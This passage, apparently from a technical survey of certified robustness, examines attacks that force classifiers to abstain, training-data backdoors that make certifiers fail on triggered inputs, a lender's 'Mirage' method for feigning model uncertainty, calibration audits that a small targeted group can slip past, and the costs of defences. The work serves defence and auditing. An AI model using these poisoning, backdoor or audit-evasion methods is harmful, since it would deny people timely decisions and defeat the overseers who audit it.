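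Reversing a prediction is harder to defend because it changes a decision about a person without any review, on the assumption that an unfair and uncertain prediction is probably wrong. IFAC also reverses predictions when the limit on abstentions prevents it from declining them all. The people whose cases most need a reviewer may then not get one.

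## Attacks and abuses that work through abstention

An attacker who cannot change a certified label may still gain by making the system abstain. For example, the attacker could delay a competitor's app, stop self-driving cars at a junction or overload reviewers. Such attacks can work even when the certifier has no flaw. A sound certifier cannot certify an input that has a differently labelled neighbour within the radius, and an attacker can often move an ordinary input close to such a neighbour.

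### Why stability to twice the radius matters

Suppose an attacker can move an input by up to ε, and the system answers only when the certifier succeeds at radius ε. The certifier succeeds on an unaltered photograph *x* of a speed limit sign because no change of up to ε alters the label, but a picture *y* with a different label lies between ε and 2ε from *x*.

The attacker shows the system the picture halfway between *x* and *y*, which is at most ε from each. The model still labels it correctly, since it lies within the stable region around *x*. But *y* is within ε of this picture, so the certifier has to fail and the system abstains. A more precise certifier would also fail, because *y* is a real counterexample.

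If the label of the original picture *x* is stable to 2ε, the attack cannot work against a complete certifier that has enough time. The altered picture *x′* is within ε of *x*, so any picture within ε of *x′* is within 2ε of *x* and gets the same label. The prediction at *x′* is therefore stable to ε, the certifier proves it, and the system releases the original label. By the same reasoning, a system that checks some other radius *r* always answers if the original label is stable to ε + *r*.

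### The same result for practical certifiers

An incomplete certifier may fail to issue a certificate even where the label is stable to 2ε. A certificate of radius 2ε at *x* therefore rules out forced abstention only if it ensures a certificate of radius ε at every *x′* the attacker can reach.

For randomized smoothing it does, apart from sampling error. By the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, a change of length *d* cannot push the winning label's share of the vote below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/σ). Putting that share back into the formula for the radius gives

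new radius ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(*pA*) − *d*/σ) = *R* − *d*.

A radius of 2ε therefore falls to ε at worst. With σ = 0.5, a share of 97.7% gives a radius of 1.0. A change of length 0.5 can reduce the share to 84.1% and the radius to 0.5. The certifier only estimates the share, so it would usually fail to certify a radius of 0.5 when the true radius is exactly 0.5. With 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, an original radius of about 1.015 is enough for it to certify 0.5 after the change in about 999 runs out of 1,000.

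Lipschitz certificates behave the same way, because the margin shrinks by at most √2 × *Ld*, so the radius shrinks by at most *d*. Interval bounds do too, because the box of radius ε around *x′* lies inside the box of radius 2ε around *x*, and a smaller box never produces wider intervals.

Linear bounds don't guarantee this. For example, the margin ReLU(*z*) − 0.8*z* + 0.3 is always positive. A common rule sets the slope α of the lower line to 1 if the range of *z* extends further above zero than below, and to 0 otherwise. When *z* ranges from −1 to 1.1, the lower bound is 0.1 and the certifier succeeds. When the range narrows to −1 to 0.9, the slope becomes 0, the bound drops to −0.42 and the certifier fails. Branch and bound would certify this case, but if it has a deadline, an attacker can look for inputs on which it runs out of time.

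### How many answers an attacker can suppress

Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* that small changes could make leading certified defenses abstain on inputs that the models could otherwise have classified correctly.

They also argue that any defense that checks stability around the received input is over-cautious, even with a complete certifier, because it treats every picture within ε as a possible original, including patterns that no camera would produce. If *y* is one of those patterns, the model may still give the same answer for every realistic picture near *x′*, in which case answering would be safe. The certifier cannot test for this because nobody has formally defined a realistic picture.

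Certified accuracy at two radii puts a bound on the damage. The table uses the accuracy section's ImageNet results for smoothing with a fixed σ = 0.5, and assumes an attacker who can change an input by an l2 distance of up to 0.5. The last column ignores the small loss from sampling error.

| Radius checked in use | Correct answers on unaltered images | Correct answers guaranteed under attack |
|---:|---:|---:|
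| No check | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| 0.5 | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| 1.0 | 52.4% | 34.8% |

With a check at 0.5, the attacker can reduce correct answers by at most 12 points by causing the system to withhold them, and perhaps by less, since the certificates may understate the true stability. The system without a check keeps more correct answers under attack, but the attacker can make it give wrong labels on many of the remaining images. An operator who wants to prevent those errors has to accept some forced abstention.

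As the last row shows, raising the radius in use is the wrong response because it makes the system abstain more often, whether or not anyone attacks it. The operator should keep checking at ε and, before deployment, measure the share of test inputs certified at 2ε.

### Counting forced abstentions as losses

Much research on robustness does not count the damage an attacker does by making a system abstain. Zargarbashi and colleagues (November 2026) count a defense as successful under the worst attack if it keeps the original label or abstains, so a system that abstained on every altered input would meet their standard perfectly.

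*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes charging for such abstentions. If the attacker needs a change of size *r* to make the classifier abstain, the loss is

(1 − *r*/ε)^*t*,

where the developer chooses *t*. With *t* = 1, the loss falls in a straight line from 1 for an unaltered input to 0 at the attacker's limit. Wrong answers still count in full.

Suppose ε is 8/255 and the system checks that radius. If the nearest differently labelled picture is 9/255 away, a change of just over 1/255 can force an abstention, with a loss of almost 0.875. If it is 15/255 away, the attacker needs just over 7/255 and the loss is almost 0.125. Giving small changes more weight makes sense because dust or a slightly different camera could cause them, so a system that abstains after one will probably also abstain often in ordinary use. But a forced abstention near the attacker's limit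 adds almost no loss, even though a reviewer with a full queue spends just as long on it as on one forced by a tiny change.

### Backdoors that make the certifier fail

Lorenz and colleagues studied a different kind of attack, which starts during training. It plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. Backdoors usually make the model give a wrong label chosen by the attacker, but this one was meant to make certification fail on marked inputs while everything else looked normal. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the picture. A real attacker might use a sticker on a sign.

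In the main experiments, the attacker could only add training data, equal to 1% of the original set. The added images carried the trigger and had random labels, so the network could not learn a consistent answer for them. It gave inputs with the trigger small margins, and the certifier could no longer prove its predictions on those inputs stable. The table gives certified ratios, and certified training here means CROWN-IBP.

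| Pictures and l-infinity radius | Training | Unmarked: clean model → backdoored model | Marked: clean model → backdoored model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Digits, 0.02 | Ordinary | 87.5% → 86.6% | 88.3% → 15.6% |
| | Adversarial | 92.1% → 91.5% | 92.3% → 15.7% |
| | Certified | 97.3% → 97.2% | 97.2% → 33.8% |
| Traffic signs, 0.005 | Ordinary | 46.7% → 38.4% | 47.3% → 13.1% |
| | Adversarial | 62.5% → 56.4% | 63.1% → 17.5% |
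| | Certified | 83.2% → 82.2% | 83.0% → 40.8% |

On digits, the backdoor was practically invisible in tests on unmarked pictures, changing accuracy by at most about one point. On traffic signs, models built with ordinary or adversarial training lost 6 to 8 points of accuracy on unmarked pictures, but an operator with no clean model for comparison would have little reason to suspect an attack.

According to the paper's summary, 1% poisoned data can lower the certified ratio by up to 95 percentage points, but the largest fall in its tables for that attack is 77 points. The 95-point fall comes from an experiment in which the attacker controlled the whole training process, as a supplier of finished models might. That network labelled 98.6% of marked digits correctly, but the certifier could not certify any of them at a radius of 0.05, compared with 94.1% of unmarked digits.

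In a separate test on digits, poisoning just 0.5% of the training data reduced the certified ratio on marked pictures from 88.3% to 8.9%, and poisoning 1% reduced it to 3.5%. The table's first row shows 15.6% for the same settings, so results vary considerably between training runs. A second certifier, DeepPoly, gave almost the same results as the first. On a larger traffic-sign network, the attack reduced the certified ratio at a radius of 0.005 from 20% to 10%. A system that relied on that certifier would have abstained on most signs even without an attack.

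These experiments cover certifiers based on bounds. Randomized smoothing has a similar problem. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) presents an attack that weakens the guarantees of smoothed classifiers by altering their training data.

### When certificates survive and accuracy does not

The attack appears to fail in one result mentioned in the first section. With certified training at a radius of 0.05, the backdoor lowered the certified ratio on marked digits only from 94.8% to 93.6%, although accuracy was no better than guessing.

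Lorenz and colleagues suspect that certified training caused this. At large radii it puts so much weight on wide margins that the network gives every picture some stable label, even when the training labels are meaningless.

For many uses, certified wrong labels are worse than forced abstention. The mislabelled inputs never reach the fallback, and the operator's records show nothing unusual, since the abstention rate rises only from 5.2% to 6.4%. The attacker did not choose which wrong labels the network would give, but even random errors on marked traffic signs could be dangerous.

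### Defenses against the backdoor

Lorenz and colleagues tried three existing defenses against backdoors.

- Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them, and then retrains the network briefly. Removing three quarters of the neurons in one layer raised the certified ratio on marked digits from 15.6% to 38.0% and accuracy from 29.3% to 63.6%. On unmarked digits the figures were 90.8% and 97.8%, so the backdoor was weaker but still there.
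- Neural Cleanse looks for a label that unusually small changes can produce from any picture. It found none, because this backdoor has no target label.
- Trojan network detection looks for inputs that raise some class scores much more than others. It failed for a similar reason, since the scores of all classes changed by similar amounts.

Checking the training data is the obvious alternative, but the check would have to be thorough, because 0.5% of the standard digit collection's 60,000 training images is only 300 pictures. Poisoned pictures with random labels should be easier to spot than poisoned pictures with correct labels, at least for digits. This helps much less with malware, where an expert may need hours to establish the right label.

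### The app store

Lorenz and colleagues describe how such an attack could overload human reviewers. In their example, an app store trains a malware detector on public data that an attacker has poisoned, and sends every uncertified app to a person. The attacker could put the trigger, an inconspicuous piece of code, in their own apps, but could cause far more trouble by adding it to a software library that many developers use.

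Suppose the store receives 1,000 submissions a day and normally abstains on 3%, so its reviewers get 30 cases a day. If a fifth of the apps include the altered library and the certifier fails on 84% of those (as it did on marked digits with ordinary training), the reviewers get 192 cases a day. Almost all of them come from honest developers, who don't know why their updates are late. The delay could also hold back security fixes for apps already in use.

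The attacker doesn't need malware, a wrong label or even an account with the store. Reviewers looking for malware would find nothing wrong with most of these apps, so they might clear hundreds before anyone noticed what the apps had in common.

### Operators who feign uncertainty

A system's operator can also abuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Because refusing them openly might attract a regulator's attention, the lender reports that its model is uncertain about them and sends them through a long review with burdensome requirements, until many give up. Such systems abstain when confidence is low and do not use a certifier.

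To show that this is practical, Rabanser and colleagues built an attack called Mirage. It trains the model normally on most people, but on a chosen group it trains towards almost equal probabilities for every label, with a small advantage *b* for the right one. With *C* labels, the right label gets

*b* + (1 − *b*)/*C*.

With two labels and *b* = 0.1, the model gives the right label a probability of 55%. If the lender answers only when the model's confidence is above 80%, it abstains on everyone in the group. The right label is still the more probable one, so an auditor who checks the model's accuracy finds nothing wrong.

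Checking the model's calibration can expose the lender, because the model is only 55% confident in its predictions for the group but might be correct for 90% of its members. An auditor can measure this gap on a reference dataset of people whose true outcomes are known. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the auditor sorts predictions into bands by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each band.

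The lender may not want to hand over its model, and the auditor cannot trust the confidence scores the lender reports. Confidential Guardian solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic procedure that lets one party prove a statement about secret information without revealing anything else about it. Without revealing the model's weights, the lender proves that it ran the model correctly on the auditor's data and that the calibration error is below a public limit.

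A proof that the lender ran its model correctly would not be enough without the calibration test. Rabanser and colleagues prove that one can alter a network's confidence in a chosen region without changing its other outputs. The lender could then run the altered network and truthfully prove that it ran correctly. A proof that also covered training might reveal the manipulation, but such proofs are feasible only for simple models.

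### What the calibration test can miss

Rabanser and colleagues report that the test detects Mirage, provided that the reference data cover the affected group. However, an average can hide a small group. Suppose the reference set has 10,000 people, and the model is 55% confident about 600 of them. Half of the 600 are targets of Mirage, for whom the model's labels are right 90% of the time. The other half are truly ambiguous cases, for whom the labels are right 55% of the time. Across all 600, the labels are right 72.5% of the time, which is 17.5 points above the model's confidence. If every other confidence band is perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error is only 1.05 points, and the model would pass a test with a limit of 2 points. An auditor who tested the targeted group alone would find the full gap of 35 points, but would first have to suspect that group.

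A failed test does not prove bad intent, because a model may be underconfident about a group if the training data were scarce or the developer calibrated it badly. The applicants suffer the same delay either way, so a regulator may reasonably demand a correction without determining the motive.

The test also doesn't measure how the lender treats people after the model abstains. A lender with a well-calibrated model could still review some applicants quickly and leave others waiting indefinitely.

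An operator could also abuse a certifier by using a model with small margins for a chosen group, then blaming the certifier for every abstention. The backdoored digit network showed that a model can have such margins even if its labels are accurate. A calibration test might miss this because it checks confidence. An auditor would need to compare certified ratios between groups, then find out whether a large difference had an innocent cause.

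### Countermeasures and their costs

Training for stability to 2ε is the only countermeasure here with a proof, but it reduces coverage. In Tramèr's comparison of certified CIFAR-10 classifiers, certified accuracy was 39% at a radius of 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. An operator who wanted guaranteed answers despite changes of up to 4/255 would have to plan on 33%.

This drawback may eventually shrink. Mangal and colleagues cite a theorem by Leino that if inputs with different labels are at least 2ε apart, some function classifies them all correctly and a simple Lipschitz check certifies them all at ε. Certifying at 2ε therefore requires classes at least 4ε apart, which is plausible for clear photographs and small ε. The theorem does not provide a way to train such a function, and approximating it with an ordinary network takes extra capacity.

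Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that for two-label problems, robustness to attack improves only if performance on ordinary inputs gets worse, however the developer chooses the region of inputs on which the classifier abstains. They find the same trade-off in experiments on handwritten digits.

Stability to 2ε also protects only against small changes to somebody else's input. It does not protect against a backdoor trigger, which changes a few pixels by far more than ε, or against people who submit deliberately ambiguous files of their own. Operators need other defences for those cases, and the evidence for these defences is much weaker. Lorenz and colleagues did not test any of them in their experiments.

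Monitoring the abstention rate takes little effort and would quickly reveal a large attack, but it is less useful against a patient attacker. In the earlier staffing example, with 10,000 decisions an hour, reviewers normally receive about 300 cases an hour, with a standard deviation of 17 if the cases are independent. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average goes off at about 351. An attacker who adds 40 cases an hour would usually stay below that threshold, yet the team of 11 reviewers can handle only 330. Over eight hours the extra 320 cases would stand out, but by then a queue would have formed. Fog and other shared causes make the normal rate more variable, so a real alarm would need a higher threshold. Waymo's new alerts for surges in requests show that monitoring is practical, although they respond to power cuts, not to deliberate attacks.

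Rate limits cap the number of reviews that one account can trigger. They work best against somebody who floods a service from a few accounts, but they also delay honest heavy users somewhat. An attacker can get around them by opening more accounts, and they don't apply to physical attacks such as a sticker on a road sign. In the library example, a limit would restrict developers who had done nothing wrong. Grouping waiting cases by what they have in common, such as a shared library, and investigating the largest group first would help more.

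Reserve capacity works whatever causes a surge in abstentions. Lorenz and colleagues advise that a fallback should be able to handle the system's full load, since an attacker can trigger it on nearly every input. A second model that runs as fast as the first can meet that standard cheaply. If people review each case in two minutes, a system making 10,000 decisions an hour would need 333 reviewers instead of 10, which few operators would pay for.

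Operators would also like a guaranteed limit on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. For small changes, the share of inputs certified at 2ε gives one, if the earlier argument applies to the certifier. If 70% of typical inputs pass at that radius, forced abstentions cannot exceed about 30%, and the operator can plan for 3,000 cases an hour instead of 10,000. That is still ten times the normal load, so most systems would also need a default action for cases that no reviewer reaches in time. The attacker then knows what a successful attack will achieve, such as a delayed update or a car stopped at the roadside.
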